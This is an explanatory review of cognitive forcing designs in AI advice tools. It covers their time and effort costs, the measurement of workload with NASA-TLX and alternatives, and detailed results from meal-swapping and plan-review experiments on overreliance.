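# The workload and time costs of cognitive forcing in AI-assisted tasks

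## What does cognitive forcing ask of the user?

Cognitive forcing is a design approach for software in which an AI advises a person. It interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's output and makes the user think at the moment of decision. For instance, the user may have to answer the question alone before the advice appears, or wait through a delay. Designers use it to reduce overreliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. The extra thinking takes time and effort, and the user usually has to do it on every case, including those where the AI is right.

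Someone who wants to eat fewer carbohydrates might photograph a plate of chicken, rice and green beans and ask an app which ingredient to swap. The app fails to recognise the rice and recommends replacing the beans. The person knows that rice has far more carbohydrate and would have picked it without help, but the recommendation looks reasonable and comes with an explanation, and they accept it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built an experiment on mistakes like this, using a simulated AI that sometimes overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest.

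Studies usually report overreliance as the percentage of cases with a wrong AI answer in which the user gave that answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter count. Participants prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, and two medicines may work for the same patient. Copying the AI's recommendation of the weaker one also counts as overreliance. This mistake is easy to make because a quick check confirms that the medicine works.

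The overreliance rate excludes cases where the AI's advice is good. The possible mistake in those cases is underreliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) defines as failing to accept a correct prediction. A design that made users suspicious of all advice would lower overreliance but might not improve their decisions.

Researchers disagree about why people accept bad advice, and the answer affects what an interruption could achieve. Buçinca and colleagues start from dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly decide by fast rules of thumb and only occasionally by slow analysis. They suspect that users form a general impression of how good the AI is and rely on it instead of weighing each suggestion and explanation on its merits. If so, breaking the habit should help. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat acceptance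 more as a calculation, in which users check the AI when checking takes little enough effort to be worth it. On this account, an interruption does little unless it also changes how much effort checking takes. Some designs plausibly do, because a user who already has an answer can quickly compare it with the AI's.

Cognitive forcing came from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, Croskerry (2003) proposed teaching emergency doctors strategies for catching their own reasoning errors before they led to a wrong diagnosis. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs made the idea part of clinical routine. Designers of AI tools have since built the pause into the software, so users no longer have to remember to do it themselves.

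### The main designs

In the very common advice-first design, which Swaroop and colleagues call "AI-before", the AI's advice appears together with the question. The user reads the question, the recommendation and perhaps an explanation, then decides once. Forcing designs change this sequence. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot conversations, describes doing so by withholding information or by requiring the user to commit to a judgment before seeing the recommendation.

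In a decide-first design, the user answers the question alone, then sees the AI's recommendation and explanation and may keep or change the answer. Papers call this "update" or "AI-after". Compared with advice-first help, it adds a complete unaided attempt and a second decision. In the meal task, the user answered by selecting an ingredient to remove and one to replace it, each from a list of about ten. A user who changed both selections therefore made four instead of two, with no typing. For the timed version of the alien task, Swaroop and colleagues recommended 60 seconds for each question and a further 20 for the revision, which suggests they expected revising to take less work than the first answer.

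With advice on request, the recommendation and explanation stay hidden until the user clicks a button, which Buçinca and colleagues labelled "See AI's suggestion". This adds one click and the small decision of whether to make it. They regarded it as a light form of forcing, and part of its appeal was that people sometimes resist advice they did not ask for. How much time and effort it adds depends almost wholly on the user, who may click at once and get ordinary AI help, or never click and work without AI.

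An imposed wait holds the advice back for a fixed period. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, questioned whether faster responses are always better and suggested that an algorithm might be slowed down when it helps with an important decision such as parole. Buçinca and colleagues later displayed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, then showed the same suggestion and explanation as in their ordinary version. Their simulated AI did not need this time. They hoped that users would form an answer during the delay and then check the AI's explanation against it, much as in a decide-first design but without having to commit to an answer. The wait adds 30 seconds and one line of reading, but no typing or second decision.

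Partial explanations keep the recommendation in view but give only some of the reasoning behind it, and leave the user to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested them on two tasks, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Each suggested solution came with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. A partial explanation adds the work of inference, but the user has less to read than with a full one and nothing to wait for. The user can still accept the suggestion without thinking, so this design fits the word "forcing" least well.

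Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested a design in which the AI gave an explanation but no recommendation. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a given nutrient, and the AI offered only a relevant fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants had to work out the answer from that fact themselves.

The remaining designs put questions between the user and the output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied this to writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan, usually of six steps, and a draft based on it. One version had the user select a step of the plan and name an assumption the AI might have made there, by choosing from a list or typing. The user could look at several steps but had to complete the exercise for at least one before continuing. Another version had the user pick the most critical step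 and reason about what would happen if it failed or changed. A longer version had the user do both exercises, one after the other. The user therefore also has to read a question, go back to the plan, and select or type an answer.

Programming education has more demanding examples. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) had novices answer questions about various parts of the AI's code before they could use it. In another of their designs, the learner explains what each step needs to do before the corresponding line appears, so the work grows with the length of the program. They distinguish engagement after the code is visible from engagement before it. In the first design, the user reviews code already on the screen, while in the second, the user solves the problem piece by piece, as in a decide-first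 design repeated at every line. One chatbot design by Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, similarly makes the user draft a tentative reply before the model gives its own.

All of this software can make users click, wait or fill in a box, but it cannot make them do the thinking that these actions are meant to prompt. The costs of a forcing design therefore need to be sorted by type before they are added up.

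### Four kinds of cost

Completion time, the easiest demand to define, runs from the start of a task to the final answer and includes any imposed wait. The wait doesn't necessarily add its full length. A user who would have studied the plate for 20 seconds anyway can do so during a 30-second delay, which then adds only about ten seconds.

Felt effort is how hard the user finds the work. Task time doesn't measure it, so researchers ask users directly. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, had participants rate their agreement with the statement "I found this task difficult" on a five-point scale.

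Disliking the tool is different from finding the task hard, since people can welcome help with a hard task or resent the interface on an easy one. The same questionnaire therefore had separate statements about whether participants would like to use the system frequently, trusted its suggestions and found it complex. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, raises the case of experts, who may be able to judge the AI's advice directly and so find it tedious when a tool withholds it.

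Users who do not want a cognitive forcing design may abandon the task or move to a tool without the interruption. De Jong points out that organisations are as tempted to do this as individuals when a competing product offers the same advice faster. Users may also keep the tool but evade the effort it asks for. In a decide-first design, they can enter any answer as a placeholder and then copy the AI's. The questions that Ghosh and colleagues used had no right or wrong answers, so users could proceed with a careless selection as well as a considered one. Users may also evade the effort without intending to. De Jong warns that those who meet the same prompt repeatedly may learn to respond to it without engaging, as people do with warning messages.

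Quitting and evading also distort the other measurements. A user who clicks through the questions spends little time and effort on them, so a design that everybody bypasses can appear undemanding. If the people who find a design hardest leave, the averages come from those who found it easier.

An imposed wait adds the same time for every user, but the effort and annoyance can vary widely. A 30-second wait on each of a dozen questions adds six minutes. One user spends those minutes working out the answers, while another looks at a phone until the message disappears. Only the first has made any effort, and the second may well be more annoyed. A study could accurately report that the wait made the task considerably longer but no harder.

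### Compared with what?

Whether cognitive forcing adds time or effort depends on what it is compared with. The two main comparisons in studies are ordinary AI help, typically with advice shown first, and no AI at all. Suppose a decision takes 60 seconds unaided, 35 seconds with advice-first help and 45 seconds with a forcing design that gives advice on request. The forcing design takes ten seconds longer than ordinary help but fifteen seconds less than working unaided. Similarly, a user may find forced help more tiring than ordinary help but less tiring than working alone.

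In decide-first designs, the user does the whole task unaided and then reads the AI's advice. Such a design can hardly save time over working without AI, unless users rush their first answer because they know help is coming. Compared with advice-first help, the main added work is the unaided attempt.

The right baseline depends on the choice someone faces. A hospital that already runs an advice-first system and is considering adding a forcing step needs the comparison with ordinary AI help. A hospital that has no such system, and would only install one with forcing built in, needs the comparison with unaided work.

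Even then, conditions with the same label differ. Buçinca and colleagues tested two versions of ordinary help. Both included an explanation, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The partial explanations of de Jong and colleagues give users more to read than a bare suggestion but less than a full explanation, so whether they add or reduce reading depends on which of these counts as ordinary help. "No AI" conditions vary too. In the meal-swapping task, people without AI had a picture and two menus. In the experiments of Gajos and Mamykina, people without AI learned after each answer whether they were right, and some also received an explanation at that point, so they did get a kind of help, but only after answering.

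Ghosh and colleagues left out a no-AI condition so that every participant would judge the same plans and drafts. Their control group saw a "Proceed" button instead of the questions but, like everyone else, rated how ready the AI's output was both before and after that step. The comparison therefore isolates the time and effort that the questions add, and leaves out the time and effort of stopping to judge a draft twice.

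## How do studies measure the added workload?

The standard questionnaire for how hard a task feels is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. NASA developed it for aviation in the 1980s, in a three-year programme of more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. It has since become the default well outside aviation. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 270 it found from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload, all but two used NASA-TLX.

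### The six scales and the score

After a task, the person rates it on six scales:

- Mental demand: how much thinking and perceiving the task required.
- Physical demand: how much physical activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt from its pace.
- Performance: how well the person thinks they met the task's goals.
- Effort: how hard they had to work to do that well.
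- Frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt, as opposed to relaxed and content.

Each scale is a line divided into 20 equal intervals and scored from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Five of the lines run from low to high, but the performance line runs from good to poor, so people who think they did badly get a higher workload score.

The second part of the original procedure measures how much each scale matters to the person for that kind of task. The person goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from zero to five. The weights add up to 15, so the weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the pairs and use the plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX.

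Suppose someone answers a set of meal questions in a decide-first design and gives these invented ratings:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Temporal demand | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 900 |

The weighted score is 900 / 15 = 60, and the raw TLX is 270 / 6 = 45. The weighted score is higher because this person gave the most weight to the scales they rated highest. Another person might give the same six ratings but give the most weight to time pressure, then performance, mental demand, frustration and effort, in that order. Their raw TLX would still be 45, but their weighted score would be 47.

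The choice between weighted and raw scores also changes how much workload a design appears to add. If the first person also tries the advice-first version and rates mental demand at 40, effort at 35 and frustration at 30, with everything else unchanged, the weighted score falls to 36 and the raw TLX to 30. Forcing therefore adds 24 points to the weighted score and 15 to the raw score. Physical demand, which hardly exists in a task done with a mouse, makes up a sixth of the raw average and dilutes the difference. The raw score isn't necessarily worse at detecting an effect, because the spread between people changes as well.

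NASA introduced the weights because people mean different things by workload, and because different tasks are demanding in different ways. Researchers still disagree about whether the weights are worth the trouble. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed the use of the questionnaire she had helped to create. In 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores, the raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. She concluded that researchers could use either. Babaei and colleagues are more critical of the weights, because anyone who chooses consistently gets weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whatever the task. The top scale can then never count for more than a third of the score, and the bottom one never counts at all. They regard the raw TLX as the recommended version.

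Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the full version of NASA-TLX, which weights the ratings. They had people read a chart, rate that task with a version of NASA-TLX, and then rate the questionnaire itself with a second NASA-TLX. For people given the full version, the weighted score for the chart task averaged 65.29, while the raw average of the same ratings was 51.81. They argue that the weights add information about what made the task demanding for each person. The full version took a median of 156 seconds to fill in, against 81 for the short version, and its median frustration rating was 70 instead of 40. Only 20 people completed the study, seven of them with the full version, so the sample is too small to estimate how much weighted and raw scores usually differ.

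The raw TLX seems good enough for comparing two versions of the same task, and it spares participants an irritating weighting step when the design may already have irritated them. Readers need to know whether a score is raw or weighted, but often they can't tell.

### Shortened and altered versions

Babaei and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 conference papers. Fourteen reported using the raw TLX score and two the weighted score. Most of the others did not describe their analysis well enough to show which score they used. Fourteen papers had changed the response range, most often to seven points. Twenty compared the scales one by one without computing an overall score, six used only some of the scales, and two used mental demand alone. The sample covers human-computer interaction in general and ends in 2020, but researchers studying AI assistance have continued the same practices.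 Some use even shorter measures, such as the single question about difficulty that Buçinca and colleagues used in 2021.

NASA-TLX scores can't be compared directly when studies use different versions of the scale or calculate the score differently. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, and the NASA-TLX results they list include averages of 1.86, 57 and 461.3. The first comes from a seven-point version. The last exceeds the usual maximum of 100, so it is presumably based on the sum of the six ratings rather than their average.

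A changed questionnaire may also measure something slightly different. Hart thinks adapting the scales to a task can be an excellent idea, provided researchers test the new version before relying on it. Babaei and colleagues particularly object to using mental demand alone to measure workload, because it describes what the task required, while workload is meant to capture the effect on the person. Dropping physical demand for screen-based work seems harmless by comparison. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo accept that this may be sensible when a study only compares two designs with each other, but point out that it prevents comparison with earlier results.

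Even the full questionnaire varies. NASA has published one version with scales that run from "low" to "high" and another with scales that run from "very low" to "very high". *Design Matters* (2025) warns that researchers have no standard way to display the scales or round the ratings, and that either could bias the results.

Hart considers the separate ratings one of the questionnaire's lasting strengths because they help designers find the source of a problem. With cognitive forcing, it matters a good deal whether a higher total comes from mental demand or from frustration. A study can report both the total and all six ratings, but testing the six scales separately calls for a stricter statistical threshold, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

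Many studies of AI tools do not use a validated workload questionnaire. Gong and colleagues searched for studies of health professionals working with AI that had measured workload or burnout with established instruments. They screened 7,328 distinct records and included 21 studies. Sixteen of those used NASA-TLX or a measure derived from it, but only seven clearly used all six scales, and another six used versions with three or four questions. Because the review only included studies with validated instruments, 16 out of 21 does not show how common such questionnaires are in the field. The reviewers excluded two large evaluations of AI that drafts clinical notes, one of them with 7,260 participants, because both relied on custom surveys. They report that only a small subset of studies on note-drafting tools use a validated workload measure, while most use documentation time, a single satisfaction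 rating or a burnout scale. An earlier review of AI in medical imaging, which they cite, found only three studies that addressed clinicians' workload.

Documentation time and similar measures are poor substitutes for a measure of workload. When radiologists in one study in the review used AI to help read prostate scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but their scores on the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, did not change significantly. None of the 21 studies used a validated tool to measure the effort of checking the AI's output, which cognitive forcing tries to increase.

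### What a score cannot show

A higher workload score could mean that cognitive forcing is making people think harder, as intended, or that the instructions were confusing. One user may spend the time comparing the carbohydrates in rice and beans while another rereads a badly worded prompt, and both may rate mental demand at 70. Educational psychologists capture part of this difference by distinguishing intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from the way the information is presented. NASA-TLX does not separate the two. Its frustration rating helps a little, but people can find useful thinking frustrating too.

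The total also combines effort with how successful people feel. If the person in the worked example had rated performance at 70 instead of 40, the raw TLX would have risen by five points with no change in the work. This could easily happen with a decide-first design, because a user who answers and then sees the AI recommend something else has a reason to doubt their answer. A user of ordinary AI help, by contrast, may accept a wrong recommendation and feel they did well. Babaei and colleagues add that a heavy workload can hurt performance, and a sense of failure can make the work seem heavier.

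Workload ratings depend on what people can compare the task with. Hart notes that raters may adjust their use of the scale to the range of experiences they have in the experiment. In many experiments, each participant uses only one version of the tool. People who have used only the forcing version don't know how easy the ordinary one is, so they may rate a moderately tiring task near the middle of the scale, where the other group rates a less tiring one. A real difference between the designs could then disappear from the ratings. Having everyone try both versions would help, but whatever a person did immediately before can also affect a rating, so half the participants should start with each version. Researchers can also give everyone the same easy and hard reference tasks first, so that they have a common basis for comparison.

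Imposed waits also make workload harder to measure. Babaei and colleagues describe a review of published scores that included two groups who did nothing but wait. These groups averaged 12.0 and 14.8, which is low but clearly above zero, so waiting does register as some workload. Its effect on the score of a longer task is harder to predict. Workload varies from moment to moment, and a rating might reflect its peak, its average or the total built up over the task. A 30-second wait adds to the total but may well lower the average. Subjective ratings seem to depend on all three, but it is unclear how much each contributes.

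Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. According to one analysis that Babaei and colleagues cite, ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so the same difference in scores can represent different amounts of extra work. Researchers have not agreed on a score above which workload is too high, and Hart thought in 2006 that the field was still far from finding one that would hold across tasks.

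The most serious doubt about NASA-TLX is whether it can detect moderate differences in workload. In an online experiment, Babaei and colleagues had 100 people type with an easy or a hard version of an unfamiliar technique. Participants rated the workload with NASA-TLX and with a newer questionnaire based on which mental resources a task uses. The researchers found little evidence that the two questionnaires agreed with each other or were sensitive enough for the questions that matter in their field. The experiment tested only one typing task, and NASA-TLX has detected many differences elsewhere. Still, a cognitive forcing design may have made the work harder even if a study finds no significant change in workload.

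### Other ways to measure effort

*A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) points out that researchers have several alternatives to questionnaires but no systematic way to choose among them.

One of the oldest methods is the secondary task. While doing the main task, the person also does a simple one, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If the main task takes up more of their attention, they respond more slowly or miss more tones. This measures spare capacity without asking people to rate their own workload, and it can track changes during the task. But two tasks interfere less when they have less in common. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading competes with watching the road. A tone might therefore miss some of the load of a visual task. The extra task is also an interruption, and in a study of cognitive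 forcing it could use up the attention that the forcing is meant to direct to the AI's advice.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG while people identified objects in noisy images. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The researchers computed a ratio of two brain rhythms, one that strengthens at the front of the head as mental demand rises and one that weakens further back. An algorithm then sorted each person's decisions into high and low workload. For images the researchers had classed in advance as easy or hard, the algorithm's sorting matched their classification 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some mismatches are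 expected because an image that is hard for most people may be easy for a particular participant.

When the EEG measure used by Zhang and colleagues showed high workload, the odds that participants resisted wrong advice were about a tenth of the odds when it showed low workload. The EEG measure reflected the difficulty of the images, however, and the study did not compare a forcing design with ordinary help. EEG would also restrict such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues had to give every decision a fixed window of six seconds, which rules out measuring how much longer people take when they are made to think. They also had to avoid tasks with text, which excludes most work with chatbots, and ask participants to move as little as possible. They recruited 45 people and could use the data of 34.

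Behavioural traces are less intrusive than questionnaires, because software can record them while people work as usual. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated workload from the chat transcripts of 34 finance professionals who valued a company with the help of GPT-4o. The researchers broke the task into small parts and mapped the financial concepts involved. They used these to calculate how much related material each message contained, as a sign of intrinsic load, and how incoherent or off-topic it was, as a sign of extraneous load. Higher levels of both were associated with lower quality in the finished work, and the association was about three times as strong for extraneous load. NASA-TLX does not separate the two kinds of load. The method also gives an estimate for every message, which a questionnaire could do only by repeatedly interrupting the work. But *Precision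 Proactivity* describes its estimates as proxies. They are inferred from the text, and one person may find a message much harder to read than another does. Researchers also have to rebuild the concept map for each new field.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the work people hand over to AI. Their software recorded clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and a language model turned the recording into a list of steps. For each step done with AI, a language model then estimated how many steps an average user would have needed without it. The offloading score is the share of steps saved. If someone took 60 steps and would have needed 100 without AI, the score is (100 − 60) / 100 = 0.4.

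To test the score, the researchers hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The developers also rated their cognitive load with NASA-TLX items, and these ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 3.63 and 3.56 (p = 0.881).

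Self-reported load did not distinguish the conditions, but this is limited evidence against the questionnaire, because the researchers were testing it as a sign of reliance, which it was not designed to be. Developers with one hour may have felt more rushed but also left more of the thinking to the AI, and these effects could cancel out in a total score. Each group also had only 20 people, and each person experienced only one time limit. The result shows that people can divide the work with an AI quite differently and still report the same load.

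In a study of cognitive forcing, a lower offloading score would suggest that users had taken back some of the work. The score would not measure how hard they found that work, because ten trivial steps count for more than one difficult decision. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that counting steps may miss effort that leaves no visible sign, and thinking during an imposed wait is one example.

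Effort discounting measures how much pay people will give up to avoid effort. The method comes from psychology, where researchers have often used memory tasks that can be made harder in steps. Participants first try an easy and a hard version. They then choose, for instance, between $2.00 for doing more of the hard version and $1.00 for doing more of the easy one. The experimenter raises the offer for the easy version when they choose the hard one and lowers it when they choose the easy one, until they have no preference. If that happens at $1.60, avoiding the harder work is worth 40 cents to them, or a fifth of the pay for the hard version. To encourage honest answers, the experimenter usually picks one of the choices at random and carries it out.

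Measuring workload as a price avoids some of the weaknesses of ratings. Every participant has tried both versions, and the answer is in money, which has the same units in every study, although 40 cents matters more to some people than to others. For a forcing design, the price would cover everything people dislike about it, including boredom, annoyance and the extra time. If the forcing version takes six minutes longer, someone paid by the task has good reason to avoid it even if it is no harder. To separate effort from time, the experimenter would have to make both versions last equally long, for example by adding a pause at the end of the easier one.

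## Does cognitive forcing make the work feel harder?

People have so far rated work with cognitive forcing about as difficult as work with ordinary AI help, and considerably easier than work without AI. They do rate the cognitive forcing tools as more complex, and some like them less. The evidence comes mainly from two experiments with paid online participants, and both used short questionnaires that could easily have missed a modest rise in workload.

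### The meal experiment of 2021

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The study took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50, plus $3 for the best performer in each of three batches. The researchers excluded 49 people who had mostly chosen to replace ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that were left out of the results, leaving 199 people.

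Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions and used a different version of the tool in each. The first question in each block was for practice, and the simulated AI gave wrong advice on three of the other 12. Three versions used forcing (deciding first, advice on request and a 30-second wait), two gave ordinary AI help and one had no AI.

To be fully correct, a person had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose the best replacement, judged by carbohydrate content and similarity of flavour. A guess would be fully correct about 1% of the time. The researchers also separately scored the choice of which ingredient to remove, which a guess would get right about 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind of design. In the rows for wrong advice, the no-AI column shows how people did on the same questions without advice.

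| Correct answers | No AI | Ordinary AI help | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Full answer, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Full answer, wrong advice | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Across all questions, people did much better with either kind of AI help than without AI, and forcing made no significant difference to net accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary help found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, and forcing raised this to 27%. Overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, while the share of other mistakes hardly changed (27% and 26%), so forcing mostly replaced copied errors with right answers. Still, people who saw no advice got 49% of these questions right, so forcing restored a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong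 advice.

Forcing improved people's answers when the advice was wrong but did not improve the total, so it presumably made answers worse when the advice was good. Each block had nine good suggestions and three bad ones, so the averages imply that people found the right ingredient on about 72% of the questions with good advice under ordinary help, and on about 67% with forcing. These figures are rough because the averages were rounded and statistically adjusted. A loss of five points on nine questions nearly cancels a gain of 19 points on three. People did not match the AI's own 75% accuracy with either kind of help.

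### Difficulty, complexity and liking

The average ratings after each block, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), were:

| Statement | No AI | Ordinary AI help | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| I would like to use it frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I trust the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

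On the first item, which Buçinca and colleagues call "mental demand", forcing and ordinary help scored almost the same, both about 0.8 points below working without AI. Forcing scored significantly higher than ordinary help only on complexity. Liking and trust were slightly, but not significantly, lower with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any rating, so there is no evidence from this study that people found waiting harder than deciding first, or the reverse.

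People without AI gave the highest complexity ratings, but they had hardly any system to judge, so they were probably rating the task too, not just the system. People found the task equally difficult with cognitive forcing and with ordinary AI help, which suggests that the difference in complexity ratings between those two conditions probably comes from the tool.

In their abstract, Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings support this for complexity but not for difficulty. Much of the evidence for the trade-off comes from correlations between people's ratings and their performance. When the AI was wrong, people who rated the task as more difficult were better at finding the right ingredient, while people who trusted the AI more or were keener to use the system did worse.

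These correlations could arise even if forcing made nothing harder. Someone who checks every suggestion works harder and catches more errors, whichever version of the tool they use. When the AI was right, the pattern reversed, and people who found the task more difficult did worse, perhaps because they were struggling with it. The correlations suggest that catching errors takes effort, but they don't establish that the average user of a forcing design feels more effort.

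Later papers have sometimes overstated the finding. Ghosh and colleagues write that the 2021 intervention reduced overreliance but increased perceived difficulty and frustration. Average perceived difficulty did not rise, and the questionnaire had no item on frustration. They also describe the intervention as making users consider why a suggestion might be wrong, though none of the three designs prompted users to do this. De Jong more carefully says that such strategies tend to require additional effort from workers, which people can put in without finding the task harder.

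Later accounts also describe the accuracy results a little differently. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* says forcing lowered reliance on correct predictions too, which fits the calculation above. But it appears to say that people then did no better than they would have without AI. In the meal experiment, people did clearly better with forcing than without AI, and there was no difference between forcing and ordinary AI help.

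### People who enjoy thinking

Psychologists use a questionnaire to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person likes mentally demanding activities. Buçinca and colleagues used a four-item version and split their participants at the median score to check whether forcing would mostly help people who already had an advantage. The high scorers did have an advantage, getting 44% of the full answers right across both kinds of AI help, compared with 23% for the low scorers.

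| | High scorers: ordinary help | High scorers: forcing | Low scorers: ordinary help | Low scorers: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, wrong advice | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Full answer, wrong advice | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Overreliance (ingredient) | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Full answer, all questions | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| Difficulty | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| Complexity | 2.64 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.11 |
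| Would like to use it | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited the high scorers. When the AI was wrong, the high scorers gave significantly more correct full answers with forcing, but the low scorers did not. Overreliance also fell significantly among the high scorers, from 77% to 57%, while the low scorers' drop from 50% to 37% was not significant. The low scorers also made far more mistakes of their own, so their lower starting rate doesn't mean they were more careful.

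The gap in benefit between high and low scorers looks smaller on the simpler measure. When the advice was wrong, forcing helped low scorers find the right ingredient 17 percentage points more often and high scorers 21 points more often, and both gains were significant. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant result in one group with a non-significant result in the other does not show that the groups differ. Neither group's accuracy improved significantly over all questions.

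More surprisingly, high scorers, who enjoy thinking, trusted the forcing designs significantly less than ordinary help, were significantly less keen to use them and found them significantly more complex. Low scorers showed no significant change on any rating.

Participants' dislike may have come from noticing more of the AI's mistakes and losing confidence in it. Their trust fell by a third of a point, while the rise in their difficulty rating was smaller and not significant. If so, part of their dislike was reasonable, since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. They may also have resented an interruption they felt they didn't need. The study can't separate these explanations.

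Perceived difficulty rose by 0.20 points for the high scorers and fell by 0.31 for the low scorers. Neither change was significant, so both could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the overall averages of 2.84 and 2.86 are nearly identical because one group found the task harder and the other found it easier. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who don't enjoy thinking as much might benefit from a stricter intervention and still accept it.

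### Questions about an AI's plan

The second large experiment used a workload questionnaire instead of a single question. In the summer of 2025, Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people from the recruitment site Prolific review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written in advance. Everyone did the same five writing tasks in a session of about an hour. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps). Before giving final feedback, 45 people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, 50 answered what-if questions, 59 did both exercises and 60 just clicked "Proceed".

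After each task, participants rated their workload from one to five on five of the six NASA-TLX scales, leaving out physical demand, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The four groups' averages did not differ significantly (H = 2.99, p = 0.39). H grows as the groups' ratings move further apart, and a value of about three is unremarkable for four groups.

Workload scores on the same questionnaire did differ between tasks (H = 73.21, p < 0.001). People found the first task, a library notice with a 22-word source and a 45-word draft, easier than all the others. Analysing product reviews, with a 971-word source and a 521-word draft, produced a higher workload than summarising a news article, with 465 and 118 words. The material people had to read and judge affected their workload more visibly than the questions they had to answer about it.

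The three groups with questions also rated how mentally demanding those questions were. The assumption questions received the lowest ratings, significantly lower than the combination of assumption and what-if questions (p = 0.01). The what-if questions alone were rated about as demanding as the combination, but not significantly more demanding than the assumption questions. The control group had no questions to rate, so these ratings don't measure how much mental demand the questions add to the task.

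The significant difference is also weaker than it looks. The researchers' test compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other. With one score per person, groups of 45 and 59 would give 2,655 comparisons, which is the largest value the test statistic could take. The reported value is 28,576.5, so the researchers must have counted each person's five ratings as separate observations. Ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other, and treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. The effect was small in any case (r = 0.12).

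Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load. The assumption questions had the lowest rate of overreliance, significantly lower than the what-if questions, which had the highest (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so that comparison doesn't establish that either kind of question worked better than a "Proceed" button.

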